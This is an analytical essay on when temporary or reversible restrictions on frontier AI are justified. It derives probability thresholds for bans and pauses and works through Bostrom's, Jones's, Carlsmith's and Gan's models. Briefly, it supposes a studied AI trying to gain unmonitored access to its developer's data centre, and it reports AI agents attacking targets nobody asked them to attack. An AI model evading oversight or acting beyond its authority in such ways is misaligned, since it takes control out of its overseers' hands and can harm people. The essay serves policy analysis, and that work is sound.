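# Temporary and reversible AI restrictions: do they need a lower probability of catastrophe to be justified?

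## The justifying probability and the ways a restriction can end

A restriction on artificial intelligence is a law, treaty or voluntary promise that stops people from building or using some kinds of AI system. The most disputed restrictions apply to frontier AI, meaning the most capable general models at a given time and the work of building stronger ones. People who favour these restrictions fear a catastrophe, meaning an irreversible disaster from advanced AI such as human extinction or the permanent loss of human control. Opponents object that medicines, income and knowledge would arrive later or not at all. Some proposed restrictions would be permanent. Others would expire, or would end once someone showed it was safe to continue, and these seem easier to justify because they would sacrifice less. Whether they are depends on the size of the losses and the probabilities involved.

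### Why a costly precaution needs a minimum probability

Doctors face a simple version of this problem when they suspect a disease and have no further test to run. Treatment helps a patient who has the disease and harms one who does not. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) restates the standard answer, worked out by the physicians Pauker and Kassirer, that the doctor should treat when the probability of disease is above 1/(1 + benefit/harm). If treatment does a sick patient nine times as much good as it does a healthy patient harm, the doctor should treat at any probability above 10 percent. Below that, the total harm to healthy patients would exceed the total benefit to sick ones.

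A ban on advanced AI has the same structure. Let p be the probability of catastrophe if people build the technology now. Let B be the value gained if they build it safely, and L the value lost in a catastrophe. Both count from the outcome in which nobody ever builds it, so a permanent ban scores zero. Building now has an expected value of

(1 − p)B − pL.

The ban is the better choice when this is negative, that is, when pL is greater than (1 − p)B. Adding pB to both sides gives p(B + L) > B, and so the ban is worth its cost when

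p > B/(B + L).

The quantity on the right is the justifying probability of a permanent ban. A restriction's justifying probability, or threshold, is the lowest probability of catastrophe at which the restriction does more expected good than harm.

If B is 100 and L is 1,000, the threshold is 100/1,100, or about 9.1 percent. At a 5 percent probability of catastrophe, building now is worth 95 − 50 = 45, and a ban gives up that value. At 20 percent, building now is worth 80 − 200 = −120, so a ban is the better choice. The threshold depends only on the ratio of L to B, so the choice of units doesn't affect it.

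Some well-known estimates are above 9.1 percent. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) cites estimates of 20 percent from the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and 10 to 25 percent from Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, as well as a 2023 survey in which 38 percent of AI researchers put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 10 percent or more. These estimates don't settle whether a restriction is justified, because the 9.1 percent threshold is based on invented values, the 100 and the 1,000.

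The rule also makes two simplifying assumptions. The first is that the ban is perfectly effective, so nobody builds the technology in secret. A government that fears a rival faces a harder choice, which *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models with thresholds that shift with the capability gap between two states. The second is that p and B are unrelated, but the AI systems with the largest benefits may well be the most dangerous. If so, multiplying an average B by an average chance of success overstates the value of building, and the true threshold is lower than the formula gives.

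### What the threshold depends on

Economists and philosophers who have put numbers into this rule get answers ranging from about 2 percent to 97 percent. Nearly all of the difference comes from what they count as B and L.

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) considers a one-time choice between adopting AI, with some probability that everyone dies at once, and never adopting it. The cutoff probability is one minus the ratio of welfare without AI to welfare with it. Since Jones sets the value of extinction at zero, welfare without AI is L and welfare with AI is B + L, so the cutoff is again B/(B + L). In the basic case, AI raises economic growth from 2 percent a year to 10 percent, and the cutoff depends on how fast extra consumption loses its value to people who already have plenty. If it loses value slowly, the cutoff is 35 percent. Under two assumptions that make it lose value faster, the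 cutoffs are 4.9 percent and 1.9 percent. These three cutoffs imply that L is a little under twice B, about 19 times B and about 52 times B, respectively.

Longer lives affect the cutoff much more than higher incomes do. When Jones also assumes that AI halves the death rate, the 4.9 percent cutoff rises to 29 percent and the 1.9 percent cutoff to 26.5 percent. This is because extra years of life do not lose value the way extra consumption does, and years of life are what extinction would take away.

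*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) gives an extreme case of this, counting only the remaining years of people alive today. Without superintelligence, meaning AI far more able than any human, they have about 40 years left on average. With it, medicine might keep their risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, for a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. Launching immediately would then raise their life expectancy as long as the probability that it kills everyone is below 97 percent. This is the ban rule with L = 40 and B = 1,360. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the threshold would be 33 percent.

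In Jones's figures, giving more weight to future generations can raise the threshold as well as lower it, so the 97 percent doesn't seem to come just from ignoring them. In a version where AI makes consumption unlimited at once, discounting the future less lowers the threshold from 7.1 to 3.1 percent if AI doesn't change death rates. If AI halves death rates, the same change raises it from 30 to 91 percent, because later generations would live longer too. The threshold is therefore very sensitive to one forecast about medicine, which nobody is in a good position to make.

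Bostrom also objects that never building superintelligence is not a safe baseline, because 170,000 people die every day and other dangerous technologies keep improving. *Pause For Thought*, an Astral Codex Ten review of a debate about pausing AI, puts the chance that AI destroys the world at about 20 percent, but gives a more than 50 percent chance of extinction or steep decline within a century if AI never comes. The rule can account for this objection by lowering the value of a world without AI, which raises the threshold. In the example above, suppose that other dangers halve the expected value of a world without AI, from 1,000 to 500, while a world with safe AI is still worth 1,100. B is now 600 and L is 500, so the threshold rises from 9.1 to 54.5 percent.

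This objection is strongest against permanent bans. A few years without superintelligence expose people to only a few years of the other dangers, and the same Astral Codex Ten writer thinks that short, carefully designed pauses could make AI much safer without adding much to the risk of social collapse. Jones also allows that it may be best to delay AI until the risk can go no lower and only then apply a cutoff.

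Each measure therefore has its own threshold, and cheaper measures can have much lower ones. According to Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026), Jones holds that even a 1 percent probability of catastrophe justifies action that is "economically large and meaningful". This is consistent with a 4.9 percent cutoff for giving up AI altogether, because spending money on safety costs far less.

### Four ways for a restriction to end

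The losses from a restriction depend largely on how long it lasts, which depends on what ends it. There are four possibilities.

- Nothing ends it. A permanent ban is a prohibition with no end date and no stated condition for lifting it. Bostrom cites the treaty "of unlimited duration" that Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares propose for advanced AI, though they seem to want superintelligence eventually.
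- A date ends it. A fixed-term restriction stops on a stated day unless somebody renews it. An example is a six-month halt to the training of the largest models.
- A condition ends it. A conditional restriction lasts until stated evidence or safeguards exist. Since 1976 California has barred new nuclear plants until its energy commission finds that there is a means of permanently disposing of high-level waste.
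- Whoever imposed it ends it, at their own discretion. One case that Carlsmith, in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, discusses is an AI company that slows down to spend its lead over its rivals on safety work. It can speed up again whenever it likes.

People use the word "temporary" for everything on this list except the permanent ban. The UK Parliament's *Temporary laws* describes a House of Commons standing order that requires a bill to state the precise duration of every temporary law. By that standard, only a restriction with an end date is temporary. Everyday usage is looser. The dictionary entry *moratorium* on Encyclopedia.com defines the word as a temporary prohibition but illustrates it with "an indefinite moratorium on the use of drift nets". A moratorium is therefore best understood as an official or voluntary halt that people describe as temporary, whether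 or not it has an end date.

A restriction called temporary can last for years even if it has a stated end date. In June 2025 members of the US Congress were considering a bar on state AI laws, which would have restrained regulators, not AI companies. Arnold and Bullock (2025), in *The AI Moratorium*, report that a new draft shortened the bar, which the text called a "temporary pause", from ten years to five. The word "pause" is also vague. It usually means halting the development of stronger models while existing ones stay in use, but the participants in the debate that Astral Codex Ten reviews could not agree on whether it meant six months, the time needed to set up a regulator, or a total stop.

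These differences matter because the three kinds of temporary restriction go wrong in different ways.

A restriction with a fixed end date may expire before the evidence about the risk arrives. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation, published an open letter that called on laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, for at least six months. Astral Codex Ten objects that when such a pause ends, "we're more or less where we are right now", unless researchers have used the months well. Brookings' *The problems with a moratorium on training large AI systems* describes a "What Next?" problem. As the expiry date approached, some people would want an extension, some a clean end and some different rules, and companies could not plan in the meantime. This is a fair worry about a six-month pause, but a sunset clause,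 the provision that gives a law its expiry date, is meant to reopen the argument. The UK Parliament's *Sunset clause* explains that such clauses let Parliament decide on a law's merits again after a fixed period. The letter's signatories also seem to have wanted more than a date, since they wrote that powerful systems should wait until people were confident that the risks were manageable, a condition with no deadline.

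The condition for ending a restriction may never be met. California's nuclear law is now fifty years old, and the California Senate Committee on Energy, Utilities and Communications' *AB 2647* (2026), a June hearing analysis, confirms that the state's energy commission has never made the required finding about waste. The federal government is responsible for permanent disposal, but its programme, which was required to start accepting spent fuel by 1998, ran into technical, legal and managerial trouble at its chosen site, Yucca Mountain in Nevada. California had therefore set a condition that only another government could satisfy. Penn (2026), in *Why California Is Reconsidering Its Decision to Shun Nuclear Power*, reports that in August legislators passed a bill to study partially lifting the ban, and that they now worry less about spent fuel than about the state's clean energy goals. If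 the ban does end soon, it will be because legislators' priorities changed, not because the original condition was met.

A restriction that ends only at someone's discretion may never end. With no set date or condition, it continues by default, and anyone who wants to lift it has to win an argument first. In the debate on pausing AI, the researcher Matthew Barnett pointed to supposedly temporary halts that became permanent, including those on above-ground nuclear tests and some kinds of genetic engineering. Another participant, David Manheim, did not believe that a policy would stay in place indefinitely once people agreed it was irrelevant. Both may be right, since Manheim's point assumes an agreement that people might never reach about AI. Discretion can also end a restriction too early. A company that promised to slow down can change its mind when a competitor catches up, and no rule prevents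 it.

So we need to know two things about a temporary restriction besides the fact that it sacrifices less than a permanent ban.

A restriction that ends delays the benefits instead of forfeiting B, so its cost is the cost of delay, K, the value lost because the benefits arrive later. But it may also remove only a share, r, of the original probability of catastrophe. The justifying probability falls only if the cost shrinks by a larger proportion than the protection does. A six-month pause that doesn't change the systems people build afterwards has no justifying probability, however small K is.

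The other is whether the restriction really ends. Every restriction that its supporters call temporary has some probability, q, of never ending. If q is small, K is a fair estimate of the cost. If q is large, most of the expected cost is that of a permanent ban, and the probability of catastrophe needed to justify the restriction may be close to the probability needed to justify a permanent ban.

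## When a shorter restriction needs a lower probability

A pause costs less than a permanent ban and also removes less of the risk, so it has a threshold of its own.

### The rule for a pause that ends on time

Suppose a government halts the development of stronger AI models for a few years and then lets it continue. As before, p is the probability of catastrophe if people build the technology now, B is the value of building it safely and L is the value lost in a catastrophe. The pause removes a share r of the risk, so the probability of catastrophe afterwards is (1 − r)p. The benefits still arrive, but later, and the delay costs K. Pausing and then building is therefore worth

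[1 − (1 − r)p]B − (1 − r)pL − K.

Building now is worth (1 − p)B − pL. Subtracting this gives the net gain from the pause:

rp(B + L) − K.

The pause prevents a catastrophe with probability rp. Preventing one is worth B + L, because people get the benefits as well as avoiding the loss. So the pause does more good than harm when

p > K/[r(B + L)].

The ban's threshold probability is B/(B + L). The pause's threshold is lower only if K/B is smaller than r, meaning that the delay destroys a smaller share of the benefits than the share of the risk it removes.

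In the earlier example, B is 100, L is 1,000 and the ban's threshold is 9.1 percent. A pause of a few years that costs 4 would have a threshold of 4/(0.1 × 1,100), or 3.6 percent, if it removed 10 percent of the risk. If it removed only 2 percent, its threshold would be 4/(0.02 × 1,100), or 18 percent, which is twice the ban's. The pause and the ban have the same threshold when the pause removes 4 percent of the risk. Someone who puts the probability of catastrophe at 5 percent should therefore support the pause that removes 10 percent of the risk, and oppose both the weaker pause and the ban.

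A shorter pause has a lower threshold only if it has a lower K/r, the cost of each unit of risk removed. If a one-year pause costs 1 and removes 2.5 percent of the risk, its threshold is 3.6 percent, the same as for a four-year pause that costs 4 and removes 10 percent. The one-year pause has a lower threshold only if researchers make faster progress in the first year than in later ones. If the first year removed 5 percent of the risk, the threshold for a one-year pause would be 1.8 percent.

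The justifying probability compares a pause only with building immediately, so a pause that passes this test may still not be the best choice. At high probabilities, a ban is better than both. In the example, the stronger pause leaves 90 percent of the risk in place, so pausing and then building has a negative expected value once p passes 96/(0.9 × 1,100), or 9.7 percent. The best choice is therefore to build immediately if p is below 3.6 percent, pause if it is between 3.6 and 9.7 percent, and ban the technology if it is higher. The weaker pause is never the best choice, because it is better than building immediately only when p is above 18 percent, and a ban is better than building immediately from 9.1 percent. These ranges assume that development restarts whatever happens. If a government can reassess the risk when the pause ends and refuse to restart, the pause is more valuable.

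The formula also includes the full cost K in cases where the technology would have killed everyone, although a delay forfeits no benefits in those cases. Counting K only in the other cases lowers the threshold in the example from 3.6 to 3.5 percent. The correction is small here because the probabilities are small, but it becomes important when people are willing to accept high risks.

### A pause that might never end

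Now suppose that the pause has a probability q of never ending. If it ends on time, the net gain is rp(B + L) − K, as above. If it never ends, it is a permanent ban, and its net gain over building immediately is p(B + L) − B. Weighting the two outcomes by their probabilities and solving for p gives the threshold

p* = [(1 − q)K + qB] / [(B + L)((1 − q)r + q)].

If r and q are both 10 percent, the top line is 0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × 100 = 13.6 and the bottom line is 1,100 × 0.19 = 209. The threshold is 6.5 percent, where it was 3.6 percent for a pause that was certain to end. Other values of q give these thresholds:

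| Chance that the pause never ends | Threshold if the pause removes 10% of the risk | Threshold if the pause removes 2% of the risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.6% | 18.2% |
| 1% | 4.1% | 15.1% |
| 10% | 6.5% | 10.5% |
| 50% | 8.6% | 9.3% |
| 100% | 9.1% | 9.1% |

Both columns move towards the ban's 9.1 percent because p* is a weighted average of the pause's threshold and the ban's, with weights (1 − q)r and q respectively. An average can't lie outside the numbers it combines, so if the pause starts with the lower threshold, the chance of persistence raises p* towards the ban's threshold but never above it.

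Because of these weights, a small chance of persistence also has a large effect. When r and q are both 10 percent, the weights are 0.09 and 0.1, so a one-in-ten chance of persistence moves the threshold more than halfway to the ban's. A pause that ends removes a tenth of the risk, whereas one that never ends removes all of the risk and all of the benefits. If p is 5 percent, the pause gains 5.5 − 4 = 1.5 when it ends on time and loses 100 − 55 = 45 when it never ends. A 3.2 percent chance of never ending cancels the gain.

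In the right-hand column, the chance of persistence makes a weak pause easier to justify, but this is a poor argument for weak pauses. Giving up 4 percent of the benefits to remove 2 percent of the risk is a bad trade, and only the chance that the pause becomes a ban improves it. A ban is better than building whenever p is above 9.1 percent, so anyone who believes p is that high should propose a ban instead.

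Real pauses can also run past their deadline and then end. A three-year pause that lasts fifteen years has a larger K than its supporters promised, but it doesn't forfeit all of B. Bostrom worries that a brief moratorium could harden into a permanent ban in practice, and that governments could keep extending one without formally making it permanent. How likely these outcomes are depends on who imposes the pause and how, and supporters should care about this even if they think q is only a few percent.

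### How long people alive today should wait

The values people put on B and L matter a lot here too. A ban is hardest to justify under Bostrom's calculation, which counts only the life-years of people now alive and puts the ban's threshold at 97 percent. But most of his paper is about a different choice, how long to wait before launching.

People have 40 years left on average, which corresponds to a death rate m0 of 1/40, or 2.5 percent a year. After a successful launch they would have 1,400 years, which corresponds to a death rate m1 of 1/1,400, or about 0.07 percent a year. While people wait, safety research reduces the risk by a constant fraction each year, at a continuous rate r′. This rate is 0.105 if the risk falls by 10 percent a year and 0.693 if it halves every year.

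The case for a short wait follows from adding up its effects at their yearly rates. Waiting means that 2.5 percent of people die each year before the launch, and each of them loses the 1,400 years they would have had if it succeeded. This is a loss of 35 years for every person alive, but only if the launch would have succeeded, so the expected loss is 35(1 − p). Those who are waiting gain one year of ordinary life per year. Safety research lowers the risk by r′p a year, which is worth 1,400r′p years of life. Waiting is therefore worthwhile if

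1,400r′p + 1 > 35(1 − p).

Solving for p and dividing through by 1,400 gives the threshold in Bostrom's first appendix:

p > (m0 − m1)/(m0 + r′).

If safety research cuts the risk of catastrophe by 10 percent a year, some delay is worthwhile when the risk is above about 19 percent. If it halves the risk every year, the threshold is about 3 percent. Both are far below the 97 percent threshold for the ban.

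In this model, when the risk starts above the threshold, the best policy is to wait until it falls to the threshold and then launch. Suppose the risk starts at 50 percent. If it halves every year, people should wait 3.9 years and launch at a risk of 3.4 percent. If it falls by 10 percent a year, they should wait 9.4 years and launch at a risk of 19 percent. If it falls by only 1 percent a year, they should launch immediately, because the threshold is then 69 percent and waiting would lose more lives than the lower risk would save. Moderately slow progress leads to the longest waits, but even these are usually under ten years.

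The size of the benefit from superintelligence affects the threshold for a ban much more than the threshold for a pause. If superintelligence gave people endless life, the ban's threshold would rise from 97 to 100 percent, but the threshold for some delay would rise only from 18.6 to 19.2 percent (with risk falling by 10 percent a year). A larger benefit means people lose more by waiting and more from a failed launch, in almost the same proportion. Once the benefit is large, the comparison is mostly between how fast people die and how fast the technology becomes safer. Both are easier to argue about than the value of a thousand years of life. If superintelligence gave people only 20 more years, the ban's threshold would fall to 33 percent and the threshold for some delay to 6 percent.

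In this case, the simple pause rule gives a threshold that is somewhat too high. A year's delay loses K = 34 life-years per person out of B = 1,360, and B + L is 1,400, so the rule's threshold is 34/(0.105 × 1,400), or 23 percent. The correct figure is 19 percent because people who die while waiting lose nothing if the launch would have failed. For the same reason, a delay of some length always has a lower threshold than a ban in this model, however slowly safety improves. When the risk is near 97 percent, launching is only slightly better than never launching, so a delay loses very little.

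But this low threshold depends on the pause ending. For a one-year pause that cuts the risk by a tenth, the threshold is about 20 percent if the pause is certain to end, 26 percent if there is a 1 percent chance that it never does, and 57 percent if that chance is 10 percent. The chance of permanence matters much more here than in the earlier example because the ban's threshold is so much higher. People who share these values and think that pauses tend to persist have good reason to oppose a pause, even if the risk of catastrophe is 40 percent.

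Several refinements change the 19 percent threshold, but none brings it near 97 percent. Discounting future years at 3 percent a year lowers it to 15 percent, because the distant centuries that a launch might bring then count for less relative to an early death. If life after superintelligence is also twice as good as life now, the threshold rises to 25 percent. Even if life afterwards were infinitely good, the threshold would not exceed 34 percent. Bostrom also finds that people who value each extra year of life less than the one before should wait somewhat longer.

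The threshold also varies by person. Someone with 20 years left has twice the average death rate in the model, so for them waiting is worthwhile only if the probability of catastrophe is above 32 percent. Bostrom argues that the old, the sick and the poor should generally prefer an earlier launch, and that a policy that gives priority to the worst-off should therefore favor one too. He concludes that people should move quickly to the point where superintelligence is possible and then pause briefly, since he expects safety research to go fastest once researchers can study the real system. He adds that his analysis doesn't by itself support any policy, partly because a badly run pause could do more harm than good.

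The mathematician Olle Häggström objects in *Full speed ahead!* that Bostrom's paper leaves out future generations, although much of Bostrom's earlier work was about their importance. Bostrom states that the paper covers only existing people and leaves the wider view for later, but Häggström replies that choosing what to publish now and what to postpone has consequences, since policymakers might act on the part already published. This seems fair, because including future people changes the answer more than any of the refinements above.

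His other objections apply even if only living people count. One is that the model measures how long and how well people live, and ignores most of what they want. Häggström expects that most people would refuse even a 1 percent chance of dying in an AI disaster in 2030 in exchange for living to 1,000. This is a guess, but if he is right, B is far smaller than 1,360 life-years for most people, and the thresholds for both a ban and a pause are lower than the model gives. He also objects that the paper doesn't mention consent. He thinks developers should get the agreement of a solid majority of the world's population before they build superintelligence. Changing B, L or K can't address this objection, because people may be entitled to refuse a gamble that is good for them on average.

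### How much yearly progress is enough

Carlsmith asks how much safer AI must become in each year of delay for the delay to be worthwhile, and estimates that lowering the risk by 0.1 to 1 percentage point a year is enough. He thinks this would be easy for at least a few years, though maybe not for decades. In Bostrom's model, the risk must fall by about 2 percentage points a year. For example, at the threshold of 19 percent, safety research that removes a tenth of the risk each year lowers it by about 2 points.

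Part of the difference comes from the death rate. Carlsmith uses 0.75 percent a year, or about 60 million deaths among 8 billion people. He suspects that the 2.5 percent in the other model is much too high, though he hasn't fully traced why the two differ. The higher rate seems to come from assuming that people have 40 years left on average and face the same risk of death at every age. But most deaths come in old age, so a population with 40 years left on average loses far fewer than one person in 40 this year. Bostrom's own figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to 62 million a year, or about 0.8 percent. The lower rate is the right one for a pause of a few years, because what matters is how many people die before it ends. If risk falls by 10 percent a year, using 0.75 percent instead of 2.5 percent lowers the threshold for some delay from 19 to 6 percent. Over several decades the higher rate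 becomes more realistic, because the people alive today would grow old.

The rest of the difference comes from counting future people. If most of the value at stake lies in humanity's long future, the main drawback of delay is the risk that something else, such as an engineered pandemic or nuclear war, destroys civilisation before superintelligence can help protect it. Carlsmith puts this risk at 0.1 percent a year. That is about 10 percent over a century, which he rounds up from an estimate of about 6 percent. A year of delay is then worthwhile if it lowers the risk from AI by about 0.1 percentage points.

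The threshold formula can take any of these three yearly rates. The last column assumes that safe superintelligence would remove the other dangers completely.

| Share of the remaining AI risk that safety research removes each year | Threshold if 2.5% of people die each year | Threshold if 0.75% of people die each year | Threshold if civilisation has a 0.1% yearly risk from other dangers |
|---|---|---|---|
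| 1% | 69% | 39% | 9% |
| 10% | 19% | 6% | 0.9% |
| 50% | 3.4% | 1.0% | 0.1% |

The differences in how long to wait are just as large. Suppose the risk from AI is now 20 percent and falls by a tenth each year. The best wait is about 8 months at the 2.5 percent death rate, 11 years at the 0.75 percent rate, and 29 years for someone who cares mainly about the long future. The longer figures are probably too high, because safety research is unlikely to keep removing a tenth of the risk every year for decades. Still, people who agree on how dangerous AI is and how quickly it is getting safer can disagree about whether to pause for months or decades.

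Carlsmith also warns supporters of restrictions, some of whom talk as if a risk of 1 percent or less were enough to justify a halt, whatever the rate of progress. If the risk is 1 percent and safety research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, the first year of a pause lowers it by 0.1 points. That is barely enough to justify the pause for someone who cares mainly about the long future, and far too little for someone who counts only living people. He also argues that demanding near-proof of safety before lifting a restriction can keep it in place for too long, because each further year removes less risk while the background dangers continue.

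The harm from delay might change during a pause. Carlsmith's biggest doubt about long delays is that other dangers could grow, for example if weaker AI systems made it easier to create biological weapons. But the first years after the launch of a safe superintelligence might still be dangerous, in which case launching sooner would bring less protection than the formula assumes.

### Benefits that would arrive during a pause

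All these estimates of K assume that people must wait for most of AI's benefits. Some supporters of a pause reply that existing models have already made large benefits possible, and that people have barely begun to use them. Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist of the research organisation Resolution and formerly of the UK AI Security Institute, made this argument in a June 2026 interview with Reed (2026). He said that if developers stopped training new models, the current ones would still produce an enormous wave of economic growth, and he called this unused potential a "massive product overhang". It is different from the overhang of chips and algorithms that might build up during a pause and cause a sudden jump in capability when it ends.

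Reed asked why anyone should believe in this potential if it isn't visible in growth statistics. Irving pointed to how widely people use AI for programming and how well it does other office work, such as business analysis. He thinks it extremely unlikely that the economy has already fully adopted the technology. People are still learning to use the models well, and he said they would keep getting better at it even if development stopped for ten years. He drew mostly on his own experience and reading, so his argument gives a reason to expect a smaller K but doesn't measure it.

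K is the difference between a future with a pause and one without, so it consists of whatever stronger models would have added. Growth from existing models doesn't show that K is small, because companies would go on learning to use those models either way. The argument works best if slow adoption is what holds the economy back, because companies would need time to adapt to stronger models too. It is weaker if stronger models are easier to use, since companies could then skip much of the learning. Irving accepts that there is a trade-off, because stronger models can do more things and probably do them more cheaply, but he would rather have the time to make AI safe.

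How far this lowers the threshold depends on what K consists of. In the first example, suppose half the cost of 4 is lost income and half is delayed medical progress. If better use of existing models made up for three-quarters of the lost income, K would fall to 2.5 and the threshold for the stronger pause would fall from 3.6 to 2.3 percent. The same improvement would change nothing in Bostrom's model, because the entire cost there is early deaths. Irving himself expects that ageing would be solved by aligned superintelligence.

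Part of the harm of a pause is that people die while waiting for superintelligence, and existing models could reduce that harm only by helping people live longer. Bostrom doubts that this would happen quickly, because new treatments need long clinical trials and then have to reach people all over the world. But if people became confident that medicine would slow age-related decline by 90 percent within five years, without superintelligence, he thinks they might reasonably wait 50 years before launching it. The extra deaths would be equivalent to less than ten years of waiting at today's death rates. A pause that let medical researchers use existing models would therefore be justified at a lower probability of catastrophe than one that restricted those models too.

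Irving's argument also assumes that existing models stay available, but safety research uses the same chips that serve customers. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, models a laboratory that divides its computing power among customers, safety research and work on stronger models. In one scenario, the laboratory first puts all its computing power into safety research, then repeats its original development path. Because its total computing power has grown, that path takes a smaller share, and the rest goes to safety research. The probability of catastrophe falls from 75 percent at full speed to 8 percent. Customers lose 13 percent of the value they would have received over five years, including all the value from the first two years. If safety research is more productive, a plan that starts with 7.5 months of safety research reduces the five-year loss to 4.1 percent.

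The 13 percent is not quite K/B, because five years of services to customers are only a small part of B, and Gan deliberately doesn't convert risk and services into the same units. If it were K/B, this pause would easily pass the test, because it removes 89 percent of the risk and its threshold would therefore be about a seventh of the ban's. The 75 percent comes from a forecasting group's judgement, and the result depends on how productive safety research is, which nobody has measured. The result also depends on the period chosen. Someone who looked only two years ahead would count the whole value of the services as lost, and would need a much higher probability of catastrophe to accept the same pause.

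## What safety a pause of fixed length can buy

The threshold for a pause depends on r, the share of risk removed. So far r has been an invented number, but its real value depends on what people do during the pause. Two one-year pauses cause the same delay, but researchers might spend one learning to control the next generation of systems, while during the other companies fill in compliance forms and the dangerous work moves abroad. Bostrom lists both the paperwork and the relocation among the ways a pause could backfire. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), makes a related point about AI risk as a whole. He rejects the idea that it is a dice roll with a fixed probability of disaster, because the risk depends on how developers build AI and how societies govern it.

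The timing of a pause matters as well, because researchers can't learn equally fast at every stage.

### Pausing once there is something to study

In the simple version of Bostrom's model, safety research removes the same fraction of the remaining risk every year. He then lets the rate vary and divides the future into phases. In Phase 1, before artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists, researchers can study weaker systems and work on theory, but they don't know which algorithms will turn out to matter, so he expects moderate progress. Phase 2 starts when developers have an AGI system that they could deploy but haven't. Researchers can now test the real system under controlled conditions, raise its capabilities slowly and use it to speed up their own work. Bostrom expects very rapid progress for a few weeks or months, then fast progress for about a year. After that, he expects progress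 to fall back to roughly the Phase 1 rate for several years, because researchers will have solved the easier problems, and then to become very slow.

This pattern makes the best pause much shorter. Suppose that research in Phase 2 cuts the risk of catastrophe by 70 percent a year for the first four months, 50 percent a year for the next twelve, and 10 percent a year for the five years after that. These rates are invented, but they decline in the way Bostrom describes. If the risk is 50 percent when Phase 2 starts, it falls to 33 percent after four months and 17 percent after sixteen. Once progress slows to 10 percent a year, more delay is worthwhile only if the risk is above 19 percent, so the best pause is sixteen months. With steady progress of 10 percent a year, it was 9.4 years for the same starting risk. Under the declining rates, the best pause is four months if the starting risk is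 5 percent and nearly five years if it is 80 percent.

These figures use Bostrom's death rate of 2.5 percent a year. At Carlsmith's 0.75 percent, someone who starts from a risk of 50 percent should also wait through the five slower years, a little over six years in total. So how long a "short" pause lasts depends on the death rate, although the first sixteen months are still the most valuable.

In his own calculations, Bostrom adds a discount rate and assumes that extra years of life gradually lose value. For a wide range of starting risks, the best pause in Phase 2 lasts months or a few years. If the death rate fell to that of healthy 20-year-olds just as AGI became possible, the best pause would be longer, but not dramatically longer, partly because researchers would already have made the fast gains. If the death rate doubled, the best pause would be a little shorter. His advice to move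 quickly and then pause briefly comes partly from a version in which the decision-maker can also shorten Phase 1.

This counts against a pause that starts on an arbitrary date and runs for a fixed time. If it falls in Phase 1, people bear the full harm of delay for moderate progress on safety. Bostrom adds that pausing too early might look pointless and make people less willing to pause later, when it would help more. Among late pauses, he finds it most attractive for the leading developer to use up its lead over its rivals, since that pause ends automatically when a rival catches up. But he estimates that current leads are a few months, which might cover the first burst of progress but probably not the year of fast progress after it.

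### Whether to wait for evidence

Amodei has a similar objection to the 2023 open letter, which asked for an immediate six-month halt. According to Ball's *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (2026), Amodei considers the letter premature because the models of that time could not act as coherent agents or deceive anyone. He compares studying their alignment (whether they pursued the goals their developers intended) to studying bacteria to understand human psychology. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei argues that it is now time to slow the improvement of AI models so that work on preventing risks can keep up. Ball reports that Amodei changed his mind because AI systems are now helping to build their successors and because a swarm of AI agents attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack.

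A government that waits until a model has shown a dangerous ability will also probably face less opposition than one that acts on a forecast, and may be able to keep its pause in place longer. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (2026) argues that time is worth more late in development, because moving too fast is then more dangerous and smarter AI systems can help with safety work.

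But a government that plans to pause later might never do so. The AI Futures Project warns that the government could change its mind, or that AI could pass more dangerous milestones before everyone agrees that it has reached the one meant to trigger the pause. An earlier pause also sets a precedent and gives officials practice. The group is confident that strong restrictions should begin by the time AI can fully automate software engineering, a milestone it calls the Automated Coder. Some of its members think imposing them now would clearly be good, and others think it would be neutral or slightly good.

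Another objection to waiting is that the model in use might be dangerous during the pause. Bostrom's phases place all the danger at launch, which implies that researchers can study an unlaunched system indefinitely without risking a catastrophe. This seems too optimistic about a system that might try to gain unmonitored access to its developer's data centre.

### The danger of standing still

Gan allows for this by separating two kinds of danger. State hazard comes from operating a model of a given capability and builds up with every month of use. Step hazard comes from advancing to a stronger model whose properties nobody knows, and depends on how far capability rises, regardless of how long that takes. A pause prevents step hazard while it lasts, but state hazard continues.

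Gan applies this to the period between the Automated Coder and AI that outperforms top human experts at almost every cognitive task. At full speed this period lasts 18 months. Hazard is a monthly rate, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H), where H is the total hazard over the period. In Gan's full-speed scenario, H is 1.386, which gives a probability of 75 percent. The monthly rate rises from about 0.005 at the start to 1.2 at the end, and three-quarters of the total falls in the last three months. If officials took three months to agree that a milestone had passed, most of the hazard could occur before they acted.

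A short pause lowers the total hazard if

mA > w.

Here A is the hazard still ahead, m is the rate at which a month of safety research reduces it, and w is the monthly hazard of the model that stays in use. At the start of the period m is 0.086, A is 1.386 and w is 0.002, so a month's pause reduces total hazard by about 0.117. Over time, the model in use becomes more dangerous and less hazard remains to be reduced. From about month 16, a pause does more harm than good. If the laboratory also moves extra computing power into safety research, that point comes less than a month later.

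The formula assumes that safety research is equally productive throughout. Gan drops this assumption and compares start dates for a twelve-month pause in which the laboratory gives safety research the computing power it had been using to build stronger models. A pause that begins immediately cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 15 percent, and no later start does better. An immediate start is still best if stronger models gradually make safety research three times as productive. If instead only half of what researchers learn from the first model applies to the last one, the best start moves to month two, with almost no gain. Waiting clearly helps only when both changes apply. The best start is then month nine, which leaves a 27 percent risk, compared with 30 percent for an immediate pause. In a slower version, where the full-speed period lasts 36 months, the same two changes move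 the best start to month 26, and waiting lowers the risk by about 6 percentage points.

Gan and Bostrom disagree less than this suggests. The earliest pause that Gan considers begins when AI can do all the work of software engineers, which is much later than the 2023 letter proposed. Bostrom also expects a sudden jump in what researchers can learn, and a jump much larger than threefold would strengthen the case for waiting. They mainly disagree about whether developers can safely keep a very capable system while they study it. If they can, they should pause after building it, and otherwise they should do the safety work first.

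### Learning first, then catching up

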